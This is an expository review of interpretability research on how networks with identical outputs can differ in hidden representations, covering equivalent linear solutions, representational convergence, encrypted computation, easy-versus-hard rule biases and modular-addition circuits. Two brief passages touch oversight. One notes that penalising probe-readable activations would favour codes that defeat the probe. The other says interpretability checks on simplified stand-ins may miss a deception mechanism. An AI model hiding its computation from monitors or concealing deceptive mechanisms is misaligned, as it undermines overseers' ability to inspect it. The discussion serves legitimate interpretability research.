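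A method that passes on handmade networks can still fail on trained ones, where each property may not have its own neuron. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large, real networks. Failing on a handmade network is more informative than passing, because a method that can't recover a program from a network compiled to run it is unlikely to do better on a language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a step toward more realistic networks, in which Huang and others rewrote small trained transformers as programs and used interventions to isolate a short part that was enough for the task. The researchers had no known program to compare these with, so their evidence is how the networks behaved when they intervened.

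## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

Many different sets of weights can give a network the same outputs. Compiling a program into a network produces one of these sets, and so does training. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. They found that its hidden layer can take almost any form without changing the outputs, unless something other than accuracy constrains the weights.

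The network computes y = W2·W1·x, where W1 contains the weights from the input to the hidden layer and W2 contains the weights from the hidden layer to the output. There is no nonlinear function, so the hidden activations are h = W1·x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network still has a hidden layer that a researcher could record and analyse.

Let Q be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. If we replace W1 by Q·W1 and W2 by W2·Q⁻¹, the output becomes W2·Q⁻¹·Q·W1·x, which equals W2·W1·x. The output stays the same for every input, including those not seen in training, but the hidden activations change from h to Q·h.

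### Two networks that copy their input

Suppose W1 and W2 in network A are both the identity matrix, so the network copies its two inputs to its two outputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, compared with 1 for vectors that point the same way.

Network B has W1 = Q = [[1, 3], [0, 1]] and W2 = Q⁻¹ = [[1, −3], [0, 1]]. Its hidden units are h1 = x1 + 3·x2 and h2 = x2, and its outputs are y1 = h1 − 3·h2 and y2 = h2. The input (1, 0) still produces the hidden vector (1, 0), but (0, 1) now produces (3, 1). The cosine similarity between these hidden vectors is 3/√10, or about 0.95. The network's outputs for the two inputs are (1, 0) and (3 − 3, 1) = (0, 1), so it also copies its input.

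RSA would show that the representations of the two inputs are unrelated in A and nearly the same in B, even though the networks' outputs are identical. The same information is still linearly decodable from both networks, since a linear probe trained on B can recover x1 perfectly by computing h1 − 3·h2. However, a probe trained on A learns to read x1 from h1 alone, and if we apply it to B, it returns 3 for the input (0, 1) instead of 0.

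In several species, the brain activity that goes with a stable perception or behaviour changes over time, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Braun and colleagues simulated drift by moving a network at random among weights that all solve the same task. A linear decoder trained at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs on the task never changed. A brain's representations can therefore drift without the animal computing anything new, provided that later areas adjust to match.

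Networks A and B do differ in how well they tolerate errors in their weights. Suppose that every weight is off by a small random amount with mean 0 and variance σ². If we ignore terms in σ⁴, the expected squared error for an input x is

σ²·(‖W2‖²·‖x‖² + 2·‖W1·x‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the 2 is the number of outputs. The first term comes from errors in W1, which W2 can amplify. The second comes from errors in W2, which do more damage when the hidden activations are large.

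For network A, the total error is 4σ² for either input. For network B, ‖W2‖² is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, so the total error is 13σ² for (1, 0) and 31σ² for (0, 1). The average, 22σ², is 5.5 times the error of network A. Errors in the input affect both networks equally, because both copy the errors along with the input.

### Four classes of solution

In most tasks, some inputs are irrelevant and some possible inputs never occur in training. Braun and colleagues took all this into account and described every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. They sorted these solutions into four classes:

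| Class | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities between hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Squared entries of the product W2·W1 | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Squared hidden activations plus squared entries of W2 | The training data determine them |
| Minimum weight-norm | Squared entries of W1 and W2 | The training data determine them |

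The general and least-squares solutions differ only in how they treat kinds of input that never occurred in training. In both, the hidden layer can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it.

To show how much a network's representations can vary while its function stays the same, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items. The network received a random vector for each item and had to output the item's place in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, is a plant and is not an animal). The hidden layer had 16 units, so its responses to all the items formed a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers found weights that solved the task and made this grid look like a picture of an elephant. The similarities between the items' hidden vectors then reflected the picture, and an observer could learn nothing about the hierarchy from them.

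Within each of the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden layers of different solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection. A rotation mixes the units, so single units still look arbitrary, but the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them are always the same. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden vectors. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities also depend on how alike the input vectors are. NETtalk fits this pattern loosely, since separately trained versions of it shared clusters of letter-to-sound correspondences but differed in the roles of single units.

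Braun and colleagues used a small random task to compare pairs of networks that computed the same function and pairs that computed different ones. When they used regression to predict one hidden layer from another, the result depended mainly on the class of the solutions and only slightly on whether the functions matched. The hidden layers of least-squares solutions carried more information, so they predicted other hidden layers well even when the networks computed different functions. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions changed unpredictably as the weights drifted. RSA scores between minimum-norm solutions were steady, but even then, two networks from different classes that computed the same function did not match perfectly.

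### What makes a hidden layer reflect the task

Networks A and B show why noise in the weights can force a hidden layer to reflect the task. For a network that copies two inputs by using Q and Q⁻¹, the average error is σ²·(‖Q‖² + ‖Q⁻¹‖²). Q stretches the plane by a factor s along one direction and t along a perpendicular one, and Q⁻¹ stretches by 1/s and 1/t, so the sum in brackets is s² + 1/s² + t² + 1/t². A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, with equality only at 1, so the smallest possible sum is 4. Only matrices with s = t = 1, which are the rotations and reflections, reach this minimum. They preserve angles, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a hidden similarity of 0 in all of the most robust networks.

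Braun and colleagues proved more generally that if the noise in the two weight matrices is suitably scaled, the minimum representation-norm solutions are the only ones with the lowest expected error. They also proved that two other plausible pressures don't single out these solutions. Noise in the inputs favours the least-squares solutions, which include the elephant networks. Low error on a second dataset restricts the product W2·W1 but leaves the hidden layer free. In both cases, the error depends only on the network's input-output function, and inserting Q and Q⁻¹ between the weight matrices doesn't change that function. Good performance on new data therefore isn't evidence that a linear network's hidden layer mirrors the structure of the task.

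The proofs cover two-layer linear networks and make no assumption about how a network reaches its solution. Braun and colleagues tested whether the results also hold for networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, and the hidden layers came to reflect the ten classes. They then adjusted one network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the raw outputs were free to change.

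For a stricter test, they used four changes that keep every output on the training images exactly the same:

- They multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number.
- They added "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- They changed the input weights in ways that no training image could reveal.

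With such changes, they could again produce hidden similarities that did not reflect the classes. None of the four changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. As noise was added to the weights, the error rose faster in rescaled networks and those with extra units than in the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. Like unit h2 in the first toy network, the nuisance units carry information that nothing uses. Once noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero, their irrelevant activity affects the output. The fourth change made the network sensitive to noise in the images but not to noise in the weights.

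These results agree with the linear theory. They show that ordinary networks can have strange hidden layers, but not that training often produces them, because the digit networks had task-like hidden layers until researchers deliberately changed them.

### Why separately trained networks often look alike

Researchers often find that separately trained networks have related hidden layers, even though very different ones could be equally accurate. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought that an ideal reality lies behind what we sense.

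"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it listed the ten other pictures with the closest activations in the vision model, and for the picture's caption, the ten other captions with the closest activations in the language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, even though many of the vision models had been trained without text.

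However, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so the agreement is small but much greater than chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Later work has tried to establish what the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of larger models inflate many similarity scores. Larger models have more units per layer, and long vectors can look related by chance when there are few samples. They also have more layers, which increases the chance of a high score because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

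To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the best score many times, and used the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold that counts as zero. If the raw score was 0.6 and the threshold was 0.5, the corrected score would be (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, much as RSA does. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another but not on the overall geometry.

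*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this contrast mixes up whether a measure is local or global with whether it requires distances to match. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one tree, then counts how many links two models share. After the correction, this score also rose with model size. Adding a penalty for links whose lengths differed between the models lowered both the local and the global scores. When a 1 per cent difference in length cut a link's weight by nearly two thirds, only about 6 per cent of either score remained. Such a strict penalty is bound to lower the scores, but it also shrank the advantage of larger models, which is more informative. Models therefore seem to agree much more on which items belong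 together than on how far apart they are.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had more similar activations than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612). The trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input and on problems they failed to solve. This suggests that shared architecture explains part of the agreement between language models. It is a weaker explanation for the agreement between vision and language models, because a picture and its caption have almost nothing in common as raw inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that measured alignment may partly reflect chance correlations, and that only analyzing how a system uses its activations for a task could show what they represent. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests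 on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. Braun's result suggests the first explanation is incomplete. However many outputs a linear network learns, multiplying its hidden representation by an invertible matrix Q and undoing this with Q⁻¹ in the next layer leaves them all unchanged. Something else must determine which solution the network learns, and it may be a preference for small weights, which is one form of simplicity.

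The training objective can also determine the similarities between activation vectors directly. Huh and colleagues analysed contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under their assumptions, the best solution makes the dot product of two activation vectors equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two observations occur together and how often they would by chance. The model is trained to get these similarities right, so a Q that changed them would raise the error. If pictures and captions recorded the same events without loss, models of each would end up with the same similarities. In practice some information is lost, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Still, Huh and colleagues found that colours that occur together in images and colour words that occur together in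 text give roughly the same layout of colours, which also resembles the layout in human perception.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identified another cause of alignment, which applies even when the objective leaves Q free. They studied linear networks with any number of layers and explained a theorem from an earlier paper, *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). Almost all the best solutions in these networks have unaligned hidden layers. But developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random sample of the data. The randomness acts like a small extra penalty on solutions where the updates stay large. Inserting Q changes this penalty but not the outputs. The solutions with the smallest penalty all have the same hidden similarities, up to an overall scale, even if the networks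 have different depths and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

Alignment fails if the steps are infinitely small, because the result then depends on the starting weights. It also fails if weight decay, a penalty on large weights, determines the solution. Suppose two networks must output (x1, x2), but one receives (x1, x2) and the other receives (4·x1, x2). With the smallest possible weights, the second network divides its first input by 2 in each layer, so its hidden layer is (2·x1, x2), up to a rotation. For the underlying inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the cosine similarity between hidden representations is 0 in the first network and 0.6 in the second. This is compatible with the finding by Braun and colleagues that minimum weight-norm solutions always agree, because they compared networks with the same training data.

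Real training combines sampling noise, weight decay and nonlinear units, so the theorem describes one possible cause of the observed similarity but not how much of it that cause explains. Ziyin and Chuang note that real models score only about 0.2 on a scale where their theorem predicts 1. Lampinen and colleagues raise a less interesting possibility, that networks mainly share the simplest features, which dominate their activations whether or not they matter most to the computation.

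### Computing on encrypted numbers

Rotating or stretching a representation leaves its information easy to decode. Lampinen and colleagues show how much a computation can differ from its visible representations using homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result of each step would give the same result as that step of the ordinary computation.

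A simple version stores single bits as whole numbers, using a secret odd number, say 1001. It stores a bit by multiplying the secret by a random whole number, then adding a small random even number and the bit itself. Dividing the result by 1001 leaves an odd remainder if the bit is 1 and an even remainder if it is 0.

The bit 1 can therefore be stored as 7014, which is 7 × 1001 + 7, or as 12017, which is 12 × 1001 + 5. Their sum, 19031, leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 1001. The remainder is even, so the sum stores 0, which is 1 XOR 1 (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). Their product, 84,287,238, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product stores 1, which is 1 AND 1. Someone who doesn't know the secret can do the addition and the multiplication, and engineers can build any logic circuit from XOR, AND and a constant 1.

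The remainders grow with each step, which limits the number of steps. Multiplying the product by itself should give a remainder of 35 × 35 = 1225, but that is more than 1001, so dividing by 1001 leaves 224. Because 224 is even, the stored bit wrongly becomes 0. Practical schemes use much larger secrets, and in 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed how to refresh a stored value before its remainder grows too large, by carrying out the decryption on encrypted data. This allows computations of any length, but it takes a lot of computation.

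The usual methods would reveal very little about the intermediate numbers. Two encryptions of the bit 1 look no more alike than an encryption of 1 and an encryption of 0, so representational similarity analysis would find no structure. A linear probe would also fail, because the bit depends on the number's remainder, not its size. Activation patching could still work. If two runs use the same secret, copying a stored number from one into the other also transfers the bit, and the decrypted answer changes accordingly. An investigator could therefore find where the computation stores a piece of information without being able to read it.

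Engineers have run neural networks on encrypted inputs, so that a company can process a customer's data without seeing it. CryptoNets, a 2016 system from Microsoft researchers, recognised encrypted handwritten digits with about 99 per cent accuracy. The encryption allowed only addition and multiplication, so the network squared its activations instead of using a function like ReLU. A batch, which could hold thousands of images, took about 250 seconds on a PC, whereas an unencrypted network of that size takes a fraction of a second. Faster methods have appeared since, but Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was still generally too slow for many practical uses. They suggest that such computational demands may partly explain why brains and trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

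There are two other reasons to doubt that ordinary training would produce such a code. First, the code is fragile. Changing 7014 to 7015 turns the stored 1 into a 0, and a network with slightly noisy weights could not keep its activations that exact. Second, gradient descent would struggle to find the code, because being close to the right secret is no better than being far from it. A decoder that used 1002 instead of 1001 would get a remainder of 0 for 7014 and 995 for 12017, so it would read the first bit wrongly and the second correctly only by luck. Both arguments assume that training rewards only correct outputs. If developers also penalised a network whenever a certain probe could read its activations, training would favour a code that defeats that probe, and such a code can be much simpler than encryption.

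## A network that learns an easy rule and a hard rule

The usual analyses can miss half of what a network computes, even when it was trained in the ordinary way and all the relevant information is easy to decode. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this with networks that learned two yes-or-no rules at once. *Representation biases* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) explains what the results mean for neuroscience.

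The input is a row of binary digits. The easy rule is to report one of them, A. The hard rule is to report whether an odd number of four other digits, W, X, Y and Z, are 1, so the answer is (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. If A is 0 and the other four are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the easy rule gives 0 and the hard rule gives 1. The remaining digits are noise. A single weight is enough to compute the easy rule. The hard rule is highly nonlinear because changing any one of the four digits reverses the answer, so a digit is no help in predicting the answer unless the other three are known.

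The network has four hidden layers. The last one has 64 units and feeds two output units, one for each rule. After training, the network got both rules right on every held-out input, though it learned the easy one almost at once and the hard one much later.

The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represents each rule by predicting every unit's activation from that rule's answer alone, then calculating how much of the layer's variance the predictions explained. The easy rule's answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance, and the hard rule's answer explained about 5 per cent.

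For a rule whose answer is yes half the time, the variance explained is a quarter of the squared distance between the layer's average activations for yes and for no. So if the easy rule explains ten times as much variance as the hard rule, its two averages are only about three times as far apart. Suppose a layer has just two units, h1 = 10·E and h2 = 3·H, where E and H are the answers to the easy and hard rules, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The units' variances are 25 and 2.25, so E accounts for 92 per cent of the total. An output unit can still get the hard rule right every time by checking whether h2 is above 1.5, just as another can for the easy rule by checking whether h1 is above 5.

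The network uses both representations. For each rule, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for yes and for no, then shifted the activations by multiples of it in either direction. They could flip the answer to either rule on every test input without affecting the answer to the other, unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answer to the hard rule took a smaller shift, as expected if its two averages are closer together.

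### What the standard analyses find

On a plot of the layer's first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each answer to the easy rule. The hard rule's answers are mixed together in both clusters, so someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network does something simple. The hard rule appears in the third component. Each easy rule that the researchers added moved it one component later, so with four easy rules it appeared in the sixth. When they kept only the top two components in one network, accuracy on the easy rule stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard rule fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

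Single units give the same impression. Most of the 64 respond to the easy rule, and even those that carry information about the hard rule usually respond more to the easy one. For example, if a unit's activation is 5·E + 2·H, E explains 86 per cent of its variance, so a researcher would probably label it an E unit, even if the network relies on it for both answers. Lampinen and colleagues point out that neuroscientists might group such a neuron with the purely "easy" ones, or drop it from the analysis because its responses are mixed.

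A threefold difference in distance affects RSA more than one might guess. Using four inputs, one for each combination of E and H, we can compare the distances between activation vectors in the two-unit layer with those in a layer that represents only E and those in a layer that represents only H. The two-unit layer's distances correlate with the E layer's at more than 0.99 and with the H layer's at −0.45. If the two-unit layer represented both rules equally strongly, both correlations would be 0.5.

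Similarly, trained networks that had learned both rules looked much like those that had learned only the easy rule and very different from those that had learned only the hard rule. Networks trained on the same hard rules sometimes looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier rules that used the same input digits. Measuring difference by angle instead of distance gave much the same results, so the problem is not confined to one metric.

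### Learning order and the many ways to compute XOR

One cause is that networks tend to represent what they learn first more strongly. The easy rule's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered that rule, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard rule. Rules that rarely applied in the training data, which the networks presumably learned later, also accounted for less of the variance than equally difficult rules that applied half the time.

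To test whether the easy rule dominates because networks learn it first, the researchers trained networks on the hard rule until the networks had mastered it, and only then added the easy one. The gap between the rules narrowed, but the easy rule overtook the hard one soon after it was added and still dominated at the end of training, so order can't be the only cause.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear rule in several ways, which produce different activations. For XOR, the simplest case, one network might compute "X or Y" and "not both", and output 1 when both hold. Another might compute "X without Y" and "Y without X", and output 1 when either holds.

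| X, Y | First network's hidden units | Second network's hidden units | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden vector and keeps (0, 0) and (1, 1) apart. The second does the opposite. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no decoder could reconstruct either hidden layer from the other. RSA, which correlates the two networks' tables of distances, gives −0.79, although both networks compute the same function.

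The variance measure is also misleading. In both networks, the hidden layer does nothing except compute XOR, yet the XOR answer explains only a third of the layer's variance, because the rest depends on which inputs produced the answer. A linear rule's explained variance isn't reduced in this way, since the natural ways of representing the rule are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns of W, X, Y and Z, which captures any function of those four digits. When the network learned both rules together, a large gap remained between them. When it learned the hard rule first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard rule explained slightly more variance than the easy one. So the two causes together seem to account for most of the effect. But the broader measure favors the hard rule, because it also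 counts information about the four digits that has passed through from the input. Even before training, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy rule did.

The second cause also affects how neuroscientists judge models of the brain. They often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the best score a model could reach, assuming that everything else is noise. But if two brains do part of a task as differently as the two XOR networks do, that "noise" includes some of the computation, and a model could reach the supposed best score without doing that part of the task.

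### Whether "bias" is the right word

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that the uneven representation shouldn't be called a bias, because it comes from real differences between the rules and has real effects, such as the smaller push needed to flip the hard rule. They are sympathetic to this objection, but they reply that the usual analyses lead researchers to biased conclusions about the system, whatever one calls the representations.

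That answer seems right, and it puts the bias mostly in the researcher's method. But the uneven representation also affects what a network learns next. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using a label that both rules predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy rule if both were good predictors. Variance may therefore help predict what a network will learn from further training.

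The effect is also hard to correct for because its direction can change. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Adding other objects to the picture reversed this. In the simple networks, some training methods combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard rule. A researcher therefore can't correct for the effect just by scaling down simple features. Ignoring variance altogether would be no better, because the original network's two outputs can depend on at most two directions in its 64-unit layer, and most of what remains is noise.

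### Features found and features missed

The researchers could intervene on both rules because they already knew about both. Someone who used the PCA plot to choose what to intervene on would confirm the easy rule and never test the hard one, so successful interventions don't show that the list of features is complete. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look, and worry that a whole field could end up studying the signals that are easiest to detect.

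A strong intervention can also mask other causes, which is known as preemption. Suppose a network answers yes whenever h1 + h2 is above 0.5, and each unit is normally 0 or 1. A researcher who knows only about h1 sets it to 5 and gets yes on every input, then sets it to −5 and gets no on every input. h1 appears to control the answer completely, but when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, the network answers yes because of h2. Setting h1 to 0, a value it often takes, would have been more informative, because the answer would have stayed yes whenever h2 was 1.

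The 2025 paper's proposed remedy is to describe the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then look for the parts that the known features don't explain. This is easy in the two-rule network, because anyone who had found only the easy rule would notice that nothing explained the second output. A brain or a language model has no complete list of outputs to check, so a missing feature may show up only in situations that nobody has tested.

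### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

One way to test for missing features is to delete everything except the features already found and check whether the network still gives the same answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that the result depends on the data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate on nesting deeper than in their training data.

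In a transformer, each position in the text produces a query vector and a key vector, and attention goes to the positions whose keys best match the current query. The researchers reduced the second layer's keys and queries to the few directions that were strongest on training data, using a method closely related to PCA. With only four directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which still got almost everything right. A version with eight directions failed on some sequences 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly.

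The strongest directions seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is enough to tell depth 1 from depth 2 but not from depth 3. The original network also uses finer distinctions, which matter more on unfamiliar sequences. Friedman and colleagues suggest that these may be weakly represented features, though they did not test this directly. Choosing the directions using more varied data might also narrow the gap.

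A simplified version of a network can also make the network look better than it is. When the researchers forced all attention onto the single best-matching position, a change that involves no training data, the simplified version matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Anyone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original network handles deep nesting.

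The same problem appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was widest where the network had to copy a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head that seems to do this copying reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages.

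### Variance and importance in language models

No study has repeated the two-rule experiment in a large language model, where nobody knows the full list of rules. Lampinen and colleagues mention work by Fel and others (2024) on a larger image network, which also learned simple features before complex ones. The simple features also tended to matter more to that network's decisions, so in natural tasks researchers may often be right to focus on a strong, simple signal.

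Evidence from larger models does support the narrower claim that variance is a poor guide to importance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) studied six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, two of the 768 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance. Removing the variation along these two directions, while keeping their average values, did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which hold 99 per cent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29 to 269. Pushing the activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as equal pushes in random directions did.

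The mismatch did not appear in the last layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, where the variance is more evenly spread and picking directions by variance preserved the predictions about as well as picking them by their effect on the output scores. In GPT-2, the dominant directions appear to be a few coordinates with huge and nearly constant values, which probably have a different cause from the gap between the easy and hard rules. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases, in which a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by how sensitive the output is to it. PCA measures only the variance. In Mistral 7B, another language model, the 128 directions with the most variance and the 128 that best predicted the final block's output overlapped by only 4 per cent.

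*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identified directions that, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to say a particular word. The part of the activations made up of a few such directions never held more than 10 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its representation of one item for that of another. Swapping only the part along these directions, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

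The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that the directions control what the model reports, but the size of the difference is striking. The other 90 per cent is also useful, because the model could still write fluently with the smaller component suppressed, although it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

Many researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, so Lampinen and colleagues expect it to favour high-variance features as well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related fault in five models whose variance is concentrated in a few directions. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, only 5 to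 11 per cent of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage reappeared, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features. After the researchers removed the strongest direction from the autoencoder's input, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 reappeared.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately even though researchers may understand only some of its features. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), one captured 99.7 per cent of the variance in a language model's activations at the end of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The 15 features that the researchers interpreted as carrying the names covered 30.7 per cent, and hundreds of others made up the rest. Variance doesn't measure importance to the computation, however, so those 15 features could account for nearly all of the relevant computation or very little of it.

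The gap matters most when researchers want to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues consider a safety check in which researchers examine a simplified stand-in for a model, such as one built from sparse features, and find no mechanism for deception. They conclude that this shows only that nobody found such a mechanism in the stand-in, and that the model itself may still have one.

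## Two ways for a small network to add around a circle

Two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers, and networks can also store their inputs in the same form but use them differently. The standard example is modular addition, which wraps around like a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The number at which sums wrap around, here 12, is the modulus p.

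In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned this task. The network looked up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each of the two numbers. These embeddings placed the numbers on circles, as language models also partly do. On each circle, the number a lay at the angle A = 360° × k·a/p, where k is a whole number that sets the spacing. With p = 59 and k = 17, each number is 17/59 of a turn further round than the one before. The network used several circles, each with its own k. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it added the two angles, and ablations supported this conclusion.

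Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They also trained slightly different networks on addition mod 59, and found that many had the same kind of circles but seemed to add by another method, which they called the Pizza.

### The Clock

On a circle, the number a is the point (cos A, sin A) and b is the point (cos B, sin B). To add the angles, the network needs the point at A + B, and two school identities supply its coordinates:

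- cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

Each candidate answer c, at angle C, then gets the score cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C, which equals cos(A + B − C). The score is highest when C equals A + B or differs from it by a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, each hour is 30°, and 12 (or 0) is at 0°. The number 2 is at 60°, or (0.5, 0.87), and 4 is at 120°, or (−0.5, 0.87). The angle-addition identities give (−0.25 − 0.75, 0.43 − 0.43) = (−1, 0) for their sum. That point is at 180°, so the answer is 6.

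This method must multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A layer of ReLU units cannot do this directly, because each unit receives only a weighted sum. Attention can multiply, because it scales each vector it combines by an amount that depends on the inputs.

### The Pizza

The Pizza starts by averaging the two points, which takes no multiplication. The midpoint is

½(cos A + cos B, sin A + sin B) = cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

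So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the answer's angle, and its distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|. It can be on either side of the centre because an answer at 180° is also at 540°, and the halves of those angles, 90° and 270°, point in opposite directions. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from.

| Numbers | Answer | Clock: angle of the sum | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
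|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 180° | 90° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 180° | 90° | 0.5 |
| 8 and 10 | 6 | 180° | 270° | 0.87 |
| 3 and 9 | 0 | 0° | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The network still has to double the midpoint's angle so that both slices give the same answer. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units can compute because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is roughly the cosine of the answer's angle times the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same formula on axes turned by 45°, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, roughly gives the sine times that distance. For 2 and 4 the midpoint is (0, 0.87), and for 8 and 10 it is (0, −0.87). Both become (−0.87, 0), which points to 6.

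When Zhong and colleagues dissected one network that had no attention, they found 44 ReLU units serving a single circle. The combined output of these units followed a doubled-angle cosine closely. The Pizza's score for a candidate is thus approximately

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C),

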